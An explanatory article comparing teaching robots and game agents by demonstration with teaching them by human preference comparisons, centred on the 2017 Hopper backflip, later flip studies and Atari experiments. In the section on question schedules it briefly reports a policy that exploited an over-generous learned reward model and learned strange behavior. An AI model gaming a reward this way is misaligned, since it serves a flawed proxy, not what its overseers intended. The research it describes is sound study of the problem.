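# When people cannot demonstrate a task to a machine, and whether they can still judge it

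## What demonstrating and judging each ask of a person

People can teach a machine a behavior by demonstrating it or by judging the machine's attempts. In the first method, called imitation learning, a person performs the task through the machine, often by remote control, while a computer records the performance for the machine to copy. In the second, a person watches the machine's own attempts and picks the better ones, and training steers the machine toward more of what people pick. Both methods are useful when nobody can write a formula that scores the behavior correctly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express either goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple stand-in formula often leads to behavior that scores well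 but isn't what people wanted.

In the same paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind sought a method for tasks where "we can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their example of something hard to demonstrate was controlling a robot with many degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving, roughly one per driven joint) and a "very non-human morphology", meaning a body shaped very unlike ours. They were claiming both that people cannot readily demonstrate some behaviors and that people can still judge them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person who cannot perform a task may also judge it badly.

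### What a usable demonstration contains

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, defines expert demonstrations as sequences of state-action pairs, each made up of the situation at one moment and the command the expert chose in it. A film of a task done well does not record these commands, so a machine cannot copy it directly. In the textbook's example, a person steers a simulated agent past obstacles with a keyboard. At every time step, the computer stores the agent's position and heading, the positions of nearby obstacles, and the command, such as "forward", "left" or "stop".

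On a real robot, each pair contains more data. For *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), researchers recorded 250 demonstrations by teleoperation, controlling the robot from a distance. Thirty times a second, their system stored images from the wrist and head cameras, the joint states of both arms and the velocity of the base. The matching commands came from the joint angles of a "leader" arm that the operator moved. Two hundred of the recordings last about 90 seconds each, so each of these holds about 2,700 pairs. Together they represent about five hours of operation, not counting resets or failed takes.

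The simplest use of this material is behavioral cloning. It trains a policy, the rule by which a machine chooses its next action from what it observes, to give the same commands as the person. With *M* recorded pairs of a state *s* and a command *a*, and a network that outputs the command μ(*s*), training looks for the network settings that minimize

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j-\mu(s_j)\rVert^2 ,$$

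the average squared gap between the person's command and the network's. If the commands are missing from the recording, the network's output has nothing to match.

According to the textbook, human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily when the controls are coarse, and a policy that clones them perfectly repeats these faults. Small errors also compound, because a slightly wrong command takes the machine into a state that the expert rarely visited, where the policy is less reliable and the next error is likely to be larger. One remedy, DAgger, is to ask the expert for the right action in states that the learner has reached. The other 50 recordings of the cleaning robot are corrections of this sort, in which an operator took over from a partly trained policy. A good demonstrator must be able to recover from the machine's errors as well as perform the task from a clean start.

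Inverse reinforcement learning puts the same recordings to a different use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe imitation as a matter of how the expert acts and inverse reinforcement learning as a matter of why. The algorithm searches for a reward, a number attached to each state and action, that would explain the expert's choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows: the machine acts by trial and error, and training adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, writes that goal as maximizing the expected value of

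$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where *r* is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

More than one reward can usually explain what a person does. Someone who walks around a puddle may dislike wet shoes or may prefer the left side of the path. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that, under standard assumptions, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. But this asks more of the demonstrator, and the paper starts from the problem that expert demonstrations are costly. In return, the machine may do better than the expert, because a machine that optimizes the inferred reward need not repeat the expert's mistakes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that plain imitation is not generally meant to surpass the demonstrator.

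### Showing the commands and showing only the outcome

A video of someone folding a shirt records the result and the motion of their hands, but not the joint angles for a robot. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve the word "demonstrations" for data that include the actions, and call a record of states alone "observations". *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rates data sources by how directly a robot can execute them, with teleoperation of the target robot rated high, recordings made with portable tools medium, and video low. Kinesthetic teaching, in which a person takes hold of the robot and moves it through the task, belongs near the top too, because the robot's own body makes the motion.

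Software can sometimes fill in the missing commands when a recording contains only states. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates which action takes the learner's own body from one state to the next. The model assigns a probable action to each step of the recording, and behavioral cloning then uses the resulting state-action pairs as if a person had supplied them.

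This works when the learner's body can take the recorded states. A robot cannot take the states of a human arm on film, so engineers must first translate the human motion into one that the robot can perform, which roboticists call retargeting. *Physical AI* lists what that involves for video, including recovering the scale of the scene, mapping hands to tools and correcting for places that the robot cannot reach. It warns against treating the results as true robot actions. The effort can still be worthwhile because human videos are abundant, while robot demonstrations are expensive and tied to particular bodies, as *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) observes.

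A task can be easy to illustrate but hard to demonstrate in the strict sense, which matters for any claim that "nobody can demonstrate this". A gymnast can film a backflip, for example, but the film doesn't contain motor commands for a one-legged robot.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging requires much less of a person than demonstrating. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of the machine's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and the researchers dropped the "could not compare" answers from the data. Hired raters received a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per answer on average. At that rate, a thousand comparisons take between 50 and 85 minutes.

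For the computer, a clip and a demonstration are both sequences of observations and actions. A person giving a demonstration supplies the actions, while a person comparing clips sees only the motion that the machine's actions produced. The judge therefore needs no access to the controls and no knowledge of the joints.

A policy that learns by trial and error needs a reward at every step, far more often than any person could answer. So the researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts from people's comparisons how good a behavior is. It gives a number for each observation and action, and the sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's total reward *R*. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, links the totals to people's choices. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains, the model gives every item a hidden strength and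 treats each choice as noisy evidence of it. Written for two clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} .$$

Suppose that clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ about 2.72, so the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers A. People also make mistakes, even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Half of the random answers favor A, so the chance becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. Under this assumption, the predicted chance can't exceed 95% for any pair of clips.

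Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until its predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example without random answers, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a less probable answer leads to a larger adjustment. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the model's output as if it were an ordinary reward. In the 2017 work, these steps ran at the same time, and people judged new clips as the policy changed.

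Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots, which is a reason to ask for a choice rather than a mark out of ten. But the totals then carry no absolute standard of quality, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. Clips with totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Another limit, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, is that a single number per behavior can express only transitive preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of totals reproduces their answers.

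A comparison of two clips also gives the machine only about one bit of information, while a single recording of the cleaning robot contains some 2,700 full commands. The comparison shows which attempt was better but not how to improve on it. The machine has to discover the commands through reinforcement learning, which works only if some attempts come close enough to the goal for a person to prefer them.

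People also cannot judge what they cannot see. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torques.

Much of the later evidence in robotics involves no human judges. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that most preference research in the field replaces the person with a program that knows the true score, because human answers cost too much. Experiments with these synthetic labels show whether an algorithm can learn from correct comparisons, but not whether a person could have made them.

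### Four obstacles to demonstration

"Cannot demonstrate" usually means "can demonstrate only at great expense". Christiano and colleagues wrote of behaviors that are difficult for people to demonstrate, and Zhu and colleagues write of robots that are hard to operate and tasks for which skilled experts are scarce, though some exist. The expense also changes as equipment improves, and a scripted controller or an already trained policy can demonstrate in place of a person. The phrase covers four obstacles, which differ in how far money and engineering can remove them.

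An operator has no natural way to command a robot whose body is unlike a human's. A person's arm corresponds roughly to a robot arm, joint for joint, but a person's body has no such correspondence to a machine with one leg or six. With enough practice, the operator can still learn to drive such a machine one joint at a time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, observe that people also find it hard to judge whether a single command to such a body is good. They consider preferences over stretches of behavior more natural, since the person can then look at the outcome.

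Controls with fewer channels than the machine create a different problem, even when the machine resembles a human limb. A joystick with two axes sets two quantities at a time, and an arm with seven joints needs seven. Either the operator switches between groups of joints, which makes the motion slow and piecemeal, or software chooses the remaining values, in which case part of the recording does not come from the person. For this reason, *Physical AI* calls for records that separate the operator's actions from the corrections of an automatic stabilizer. Better hardware helps a great deal. The monograph describes leader arms with the same joints as the robot, which let the operator set all the joints together and feel where they reach their limits.

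Some motions are too fast for the operator, or demand a skill that few operators have. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a person supervised a learning policy and could take control when it went wrong. The person sometimes failed to react in time or took over too late to prevent a crash. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the person had seen the error and was waiting to see if the policy would recover. Even so, seeing a mistake did not guarantee that the person could produce the right command in time. A judge can replay a clip or slow it down, but an operator can slow the task down only in a simulator.

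A goal above human performance is the one obstacle to demonstration that no controller removes, because the person cannot perform at that level. Pure imitation then sets too low a target. Zhang and colleagues report an encouraging 2018 result in which an agent trained on people's running approval and disapproval outperformed those people at the task. The trainers could do the task themselves, though less well, so they could follow what the agent was doing. Someone who cannot follow an agent's behavior has less basis for judging it.

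## The simulated backflip

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind each announced their preference method with a video of a simulated robot doing a backflip. The robot, Hopper, is a standard test body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It has a torso and one jointed leg, and it moves in two dimensions, so it can fall forward or backward but not sideways. Hopper learned the flip from people who compared clips of its attempts. Other researchers have since taught machines to flip using videos and motion recordings of people, so we can compare teaching the behavior by judging it with teaching it by demonstration.

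### From random movement to a flip

Training begins with a policy that issues random commands. The computer records the robot's movements and cuts the recordings into 1.5-second clips. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. The researchers kept the same settings for the backflip, so about 225 of its 900 comparisons probably showed an untrained Hopper.

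The computer then chose which clips to show. The researchers trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random sample of the answers collected so far. The models therefore tended to agree where the answers left little doubt and to differ elsewhere. The computer drew about ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it would show a person, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give clip A a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of beating clip B, the variance of these predictions is about 0.107, and the person's answer will show which model was furthest off. If all three give 80%, the variance is zero and the answer will probably change the models little.

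The researchers called this rule a crude approximation, because disagreement among models is not the same as the value of an answer. In some of their tasks, the rule led to worse results than choosing pairs at random.

A person then watches the two clips and answers, and the computer refits the models with the new answer included. For each model, it sets aside about 37% of the answers to check that the model can predict choices it was not fitted to. The scale of a model's totals is arbitrary, so the computer rescales each output before averaging the three. The average is the reward for the next round of reinforcement learning.

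For that round the researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. They wanted an algorithm that tolerates a changing reward, since every batch of answers alters it a little. The adjusted policy then produces new behavior, and the computer cuts new clips from it.

People answer most often at the start. After *T* million steps of training, the planned rate of questions is

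$$\frac{2}{T+2}$$

of the initial rate, which means half the rate after two million steps and a quarter after six million. The questions cannot stop too early, though. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe what happened when they did. The policy went on exploring and reached situations about which nobody had given an answer. The reward model had to guess, sometimes guessed too high, and the policy learned strange behavior that exploited the error. A judge therefore has to stay available while the machine learns. Someone who records demonstrations for plain behavioral cloning can finish before training begins.

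### Nine hundred comparisons and a hand-written formula

After 900 comparisons, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation running much faster than real time. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of that experience. The policy had to learn everything else, including every command to the joints, through reinforcement learning.

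The researchers taught a second robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward while standing on one leg. Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional model of a running animal with a front and a back leg. It takes six commands per control step, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library of simulated tasks. The training took 800 comparisons, again in under an hour.

OpenAI also published a rival. Its researchers had spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and their code amounts to

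$$r=\omega\,(1+0.3\,h+0.1\,p+0.05\,v).$$

Here ω is the speed at which the torso rotates backward, *h* is its height and *v* is its backward speed. The term *p* is the sum of each of the three joints' commands times that joint's speed, so it grows when the joints move fast in the direction of the commands. A Hopper that stands still gets a reward of 0, while one that rotates backward at 5 radians a second, with *h* = 1.5, *p* = 2 and *v* = 1, gets 5 × 1.7 = 8.5 at that step.

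Hopper flips when trained on this formula, but OpenAI found the motion "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The formula has no term for landing upright or moving smoothly, and Hopper only needs to land well enough to start rotating again. A person comparing clips can favor a clean landing without deciding how many points it is worth.

The contest was informal, and the people who had developed the preference method also wrote the rival formula and judged which flip looked better. The formula also weakens the 2017 paper's claim that it is unclear how to engineer a reward for behaviors like the backflip. Four measured quantities and two hours of work were enough to make Hopper flip, even if the result was ugly. The contest compared judging with writing a formula, and OpenAI called the backflip simple to judge but challenging to specify, which leaves open how hard it would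 be to demonstrate.

### What an operator would have to supply

Hopper has three driven joints, roughly a hip, a knee and an ankle, so a demonstration in the strict sense must contain three commands for every control step.

The number of steps per second differs between sources. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the OpenAI software that the researchers used, gives Hopper a default control step of 0.008 seconds, or 125 steps and 375 commands a second. But Christiano and colleagues state that their 1.5-second clips contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task, which implies only 10 to 40 steps, or 30 to 120 commands, a second. They may have used a longer control step or shown the clips in slow motion. At these rates, an operator would have to supply between 120 and 1,500 numbers in the four seconds that a judge needs for one answer.

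A person could command all three of Hopper's joints at once with an ordinary game controller, which has two thumbsticks with two axes each, so the number of joints isn't the obstacle to demonstrating a backflip. Hopper's body is non-human, like the one in the 2017 paper's example, but it lacks that example's many degrees of freedom.

The flip is hard to perform because of Hopper's body, the speed of the movement and the kind of command involved. No operator has had to balance a body that consists of a single leg, with a knee and an ankle but no arms. Hopper's commands are torques, so the operator would have to set how hard each joint pushes, whereas a person can picture where the joint should go. The operator would also have little chance to correct a bad start. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) observe in *DeepMimic* that the outcome of flips is highly sensitive to the conditions at takeoff,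 and that most ways of jumping fail.

An operator could make all of this easier. Hopper exists only in a simulator, so the operator could slow the simulation down. At one control step per second of real time, a flip that lasts 1.5 seconds at the default rate would take about three minutes. A small controller at each joint could convert a target angle into torque, which is how Peng and colleagues drive their simulated characters. The operator could also save the simulation's state after a good takeoff and practice only the landing from there.

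In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning on known rewards and with synthetic labels, but they did not report having a person try to control the simulated robot, Hopper. People would plausibly find Hopper's backflip hard to demonstrate, but the experiments didn't test this.

### How far the judging results reach

The people who judged the flip and the one-legged walk had written the paper, so they understood the method and knew what their answers were for. Leike and colleagues nevertheless wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough to teach new behaviors such as backflips. That claim goes further than the paper, in which no outsider taught the flip. The paper's evidence for the flip is a video and a statement that Hopper performs it consistently. It reports no success rate over repeated training runs.

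Later releases add little. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced *rl-teacher*, free software for experiments of this kind. Its developers restate the 2017 claim more bluntly, as one about behavior that a person can recognize but "cannot demonstrate". Their examples include a Hopper backflip, and they say they cherry-picked all the videos. *Learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction with the same title as an OpenAI announcement, lists a simple test environment and two Atari games as its milestones, but no backflip.

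The better evidence about outside judges comes from eight standard robot tasks that already had a score. In two, the machine balances one or two pendulums, and in another an arm reaches for a target. The other five require a robot to travel, and the robots are Hopper, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant. Christiano and colleagues hid the score during training and used it only to measure the result. They also stopped the simulator from ending an attempt when a robot fell over, because an early end would have revealed that falling is bad.

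With 700 human comparisons per task, which took less than an hour to answer, the method came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score in all eight tasks. Depending on the task, a person's answer was anywhere from half as useful to just as useful as a synthetic label.

On Ant, people's labels worked clearly better than the synthetic ones. People had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the small bonus for standing in the official score. Ant has eight driven joints, according to EnvPool, and its body is about as unlike a person's as Hopper's is. Of the 2017 robot results, this one is closest to the situation in the paper's claim, although nobody tried to demonstrate Ant's walk either.

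These results have weaknesses. Each curve with human answers comes from a single training run, while the others average five, and reinforcement learning results often vary between runs. An author supplied the answers for Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short. Progress on Hopper was uneven because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule.

The contractors were also given a rule. For Hopper, the instructions defined the robot's center as the joint closest to its pointed end. The contractors were to prefer the clip in which that joint moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties. People can evidently apply such a rule within seconds to a body they have never controlled. Judging a backflip requires more, because the judge has to decide whether half a rotation with a good landing is better than a full rotation with a crash.

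The researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames instead of clips. A single frame of a backflip is hard to judge because an upside-down Hopper could be flipping or falling. The researchers learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true.

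The close match with the true score also depends on the torque penalty having been removed from that score. Without it, the eight tasks measure only how well people judge visible movement and not strain on motors, which does no harm in a simulator but can stop a real robot.

### One video and 350 ratings

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, used one video of a backflip to teach Hopper the move. A person still judged Hopper's attempts, but now saw 0.3 seconds of the video next to 0.3 seconds of an attempt and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions were the reward for TRPO. As in 2017, the rating, the fitting of the network and Hopper's training all happened at the same time.

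In the main test, the video showed another Hopper, which had learned to flip from the hand-written reward. The researchers compared three ways of training by the highest total the robot reached on that reward and by the number of flips it did in eight seconds, which they counted by eye.

| What the robot trained on | Human answers | Highest total on the hand-written reward | Flips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
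| Hand-written reward | none | 19,859.81 | 2 |
| Comparisons between clips, as in 2017 | 350 | 2,064.27 | 1 |
| Similarity to one video | 350 | 3,365.18 | 2 |

The flip counts are more useful than the reward totals. The robot trained on the hand-written reward naturally scored higher on it, with almost six times the video-trained robot's total, but both completed two flips. The formula multiplies rotation by bonuses for height and fast joints, so robots that flip equally often can score very differently.

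Hopper managed one more flip with video than with comparisons alone. But 350 answers is well under half of the 900 used in the 2017 paper, so the older method had less feedback than in its own successful run. A rating on a five-point scale can also carry up to 2.3 bits of information, while a comparison can carry only one. The table reports best results without any spread between runs. These results suggest that a video helps when human answers are scarce, but they can't show that comparisons fail, since 900 of them had already worked.

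In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the video of a robot with a six-second YouTube clip of a person doing a backflip. Hopper's body has little in common with a person's, and the researchers acknowledged that it is ambiguous which human poses correspond to which of Hopper's. After 365 ratings, 200 of them from the random stage, Hopper performed a backflip. The evidence is a sequence of images, with no count of flips or success rate.

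The learned reward was rough. In a preliminary test on clips of random behavior, the version of the network that the researchers later used predicted the exact rating only about 42% of the time, though most of its errors were small. Learning still succeeded, perhaps because feedback continued during training and corrected the network's predictions for the kinds of behavior the policy was moving toward.

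The YouTube clip contains no commands for Hopper, but it showed what the robot should do. The human raters then made a comparison that would have been difficult for software. Programs that track a person's pose in a film look for arms, legs and a head, and Gandhi and colleagues point out that methods built on such programs work only for bodies the programs can handle. A person can look at a one-legged machine in the air and see how closely it resembles a gymnast at the same moment of a flip. In this experiment, the demonstration and the ratings worked together, and people could judge the robot even though its body was very different from the gymnast's.

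### Flips from motion capture and film

For bodies closer to our own, a recording can do more of the work. In *DeepMimic*, a simulated humanoid learned a backflip from a motion-capture clip of 1.75 seconds. Motion capture records how a person's joints move, but not the forces that move them. The policy therefore had to find its own commands, 36 numbers at each of 30 steps a second. Reinforcement learning found them through a reward for staying close to the recording:

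$$r=0.65\,r_{\text{pose}}+0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}}+0.15\,r_{\text{hands, feet}}+0.1\,r_{\text{center of mass}} .$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the character gets further from the recording. For the pose, the computer squares the error in each joint angle, in radians, adds up the squares, and raises *e* to the power of minus twice that sum. A sum of 0.1 gives 0.82, and a sum of 1 gives 0.14.

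Learning the flip took 72 million steps of experience, or about 670 hours of simulated time. That is almost ten times Hopper's 70 hours, for a much more complex body. Peng and colleagues also had to start many attempts from poses in the recording, so that the character sometimes began in midair, already upside down. A character that always starts on the ground has to jump well before it can learn that turning over earns reward.

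Without these midair starts, the character never learned to flip and only made a small backward hop while staying upright. In this comparison, the hop earned a reward of 0.730 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the full method's 0.791. The researchers discovered the problem by looking at the motion. So even when a recording supplies the goal, a human judge can notice a failure that the formula scores almost as highly as success.

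Motion capture normally requires a studio and equipment. *SFV* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary YouTube clips instead. One program estimated the person's pose in each frame, another step smoothed the estimates into a continuous motion, and reinforcement learning then trained a simulated humanoid to imitate that motion. Pose-tracking programs of the time struggled with people who were upside down, because most training photographs show people upright, so the researchers also trained theirs on rotated copies of the photographs.

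The humanoid learned two backflips in this way, each from a single clip of about two seconds. Training took 146 and 198 million steps of experience, and the humanoid scored 0.741 and 0.653 on the same kind of scale. A simulated model of Atlas, a heavy humanoid robot, also learned one of the flips but followed the motion much less closely, scoring 0.318. These scores measure closeness to the reconstructed motion, which may itself be physically impossible in places, so they are not success rates.

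### Flips on real robots

Researchers have also trained humanoid robots to flip, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used physical robots. *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a training method in which a force supports the humanoid and fades as it improves. The robot's success rate at the backflip rose above 90% during training.

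In *OmniRetarget* (2025), a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 meters tall, jumped off a wall into a backward flip. It succeeded in all five attempts. The motion came from a commercial animation library. The robot turned so fast that it needed a sensor that could measure more than 15 radians (about 2.4 full rotations) per second.

*OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which a single policy performed seven different flips on a real G1 and completed 53 of 55 attempts (96%). An attempt counted as a success if nobody had to intervene and no safety system stopped the robot. The reference motions came from motion-capture and animation libraries, and software retargeted them to the robot's body. The researchers first trained a separate policy for each motion, then used these policies, instead of a person, as the experts that taught the shared policy by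 the DAgger method. A human expert would have had to set 29 joints 50 times a second, or 1,450 numbers every second.

In the simplest sense, people can show a robot how to flip, and humanoid robots now learn real flips from such recordings. No person steered the robot's joints through the motion in any of these cases, so the narrower claim about commands still holds. But training no longer needs a person's commands when there is a recording of the movement and a simulator for practice. Hopper's backflip is good evidence that comparisons convey a goal quickly, but it is weak evidence that judging can teach what showing cannot, since Hopper later learned the flip with the help of a film.

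Wang and colleagues' policy performed flips unreliably on a real robot until they trained it with realistic limits on the torque each motor can produce at a given speed. For motions such as backflips, they also penalized hard braking at the knees, which can overload the electronics. Both measures concern torque, which the 2017 experiments left out of the score. Torque is hard to see in a clip, so a person comparing two flips might well prefer the one that triggers the robot's safety cutoff. On real hardware, judging by eye would need to be combined with a penalty based on sensor readings.

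It is harder to record a person demonstrating a motion for a robot whose body is nothing like a human's, but the reference motion does not have to come from a person. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), researchers trained robots built like bicycles to do front flips. They trained a policy on a rough reference motion, used the motion that policy produced as a better reference, and trained again. With the refined reference, 93% of training attempts ran to the end without a failure, compared with 49% with the original. Several physical robots then performed the flip.

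A simulated robot can learn a stunt partly from a video of a person failing at it. *Track-and-Complete* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) used videos of failed stunts, including a backflip. A simulated G1 copied the person's motion up to about the point where the attempt began to fail. From there, a reward for completing the task took over, which the AI model GPT-5 had written from frames of the video. The robot completed the backflip in 41.7% of trials. When it trained on the task reward alone, it stayed on its feet every time and never flipped.

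Idrees and Choi attribute the modest result to the reward, which gave 95% of its weight to landing in the right place and standing steadily, and only 5% to turning upside down. When the guidance from the video ended early, the robot jumped backward and landed without a full rotation, much like the *DeepMimic* character that started only from the ground. Success rose when the guidance lasted until the robot was upside down, so the failed human attempt in the video supplied the part of the backflip that the written reward barely counted.

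## Atari games, where both kinds of teaching were tested

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, are useful for comparing demonstrating with judging because people can do both. A person using the joystick and single button can give 18 commands, and a program playing the game chooses from the same 18. A recording of a person's play is therefore a demonstration in the strict sense, because it contains every command in a form the program can use directly. Each game also keeps a score, which researchers can hide during training and use afterward to measure what the program learned. The main obstacle to demonstrating is that the player may not be good enough.

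### Seven games and 5,500 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents, programs that act in an environment, on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons per game. They used the training loop that taught Hopper its backflip, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not use it. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it, because a short clip often makes little sense to someone who has never played. They then chose the clip in which "better things happen", such as the player shooting an enemy ship instead of getting shot.

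In the shooting game BeamRider and the table tennis game Pong, agents trained on synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the scores of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, even with only 3,300 labels. In the submarine game Seaquest and in Q\*bert, they came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved considerably but never caught up. On most games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each human result comes from a single training run.

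Q\*bert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors, and the agent that learned from people's answers never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game confuse viewers. The algorithm did eventually learn the game from correct synthetic labels for clips of the same length, so the problem was probably the answers people gave.

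In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on people's judgments did better than the one trained on synthetic labels. The driver earns points by passing other cars, but an agent that tries random commands seldom passes any, so it learns little from the score. The contractors preferred clips in which the car made any progress toward passing another. Researchers call giving credit for such steps toward a goal reward shaping. The agent trained on the contractors' choices beat the reinforcement learning algorithm that the researchers had trained on the real score, and did about as well as an older algorithm called DQN.

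The researchers also taught an Enduro agent to keep level with the other cars, which the score does not reward. This took roughly 1,300 comparisons, which they answered themselves, and four million frames of play. The agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. A person could easily demonstrate the behavior with the joystick, but nobody compared the two ways of teaching it. The experiment shows that comparisons can replace a game's goal with another, but not that they were necessary to do so.

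Comparisons were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or \$36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training on a rented computer cost about \$25. Because these costs were similar, they concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. Their estimate works out to 3.6 seconds per answer, but they report an average of up to five seconds, which would raise the labor cost to about \$50. Neither figure includes failed experiments or the time spent instructing contractors.

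### An expert's recordings on the same games

The 2017 experiments on Atari included no demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used both demonstrations and preferences in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They kept six of the seven games, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has great trouble finding rewards by chance.

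The recordings came from an expert game tester, who had made them for Hester, Večerík and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. There were three to nine episodes of each game, which amounts to between 12 and 84 minutes of play. Ibarz and colleagues compared four ways of training an agent:

- Imitation alone, in which the agent copies the tester's commands and gets no further practice.
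- Comparisons alone, as in 2017.
- Demonstrations and comparisons together. The agent first copies the tester and then practices with a reward model fitted to comparisons.
- The same combination with automatic labels. The computer pairs each of the agent's early clips with a random clip of the tester and marks the tester's clip as better. The first 500 pairs contain 1,000 clips, so they yield 1,000 extra answers without any human work.

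Agents trained with comparisons got 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 of them. Even the largest number covers less than 1% of the 50 million steps in a training run. Most runs used synthetic labels, and human contractors judged clips only for agents that also had the tester's recordings, so the study mainly measures what correct comparisons can achieve.

The agent learned with a version of DQN, in which a network estimates a value *Q* for each command: the total reward that the agent can expect after giving it. The agent nearly always gives the command with the highest value. To use the recordings, training adds a penalty for each recorded situation *s*, in which the tester gave the command *a*<sub>E</sub>:

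$$J_E=\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a)+m(a)\,]-Q(s,a_E).$$

The margin *m* is 0 for the tester's command and 1 for every other. If the tester's command has a value of 5 and the best alternative has a value of 4.6, the penalty is 4.6 + 1 − 5 = 0.6. The penalty is zero only when the value of the tester's command is at least 1 higher than that of every alternative. Because the penalty applies throughout training, the agent learns from the reward model while still being pushed toward the tester's recorded choices.

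### Beating imitation and beating the tester

The table lists average scores. The runs with comparisons used 6,800 synthetic labels, and the imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings.

| Game | Tester | Imitation alone | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 |
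| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | chart only | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

Imitation alone did worse than the tester in all 42 games that Hester and colleagues tried. Pure imitation rewards agreement with the recorded commands and cannot favor better ones, so even a perfect copy would only equal the tester. Real copies do worse, partly because in most games the network could not reproduce all of the tester's choices even in the recorded situations. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information missing from the last four frames, which are all the agent sees. Small errors also compound once the copy is playing by itself.

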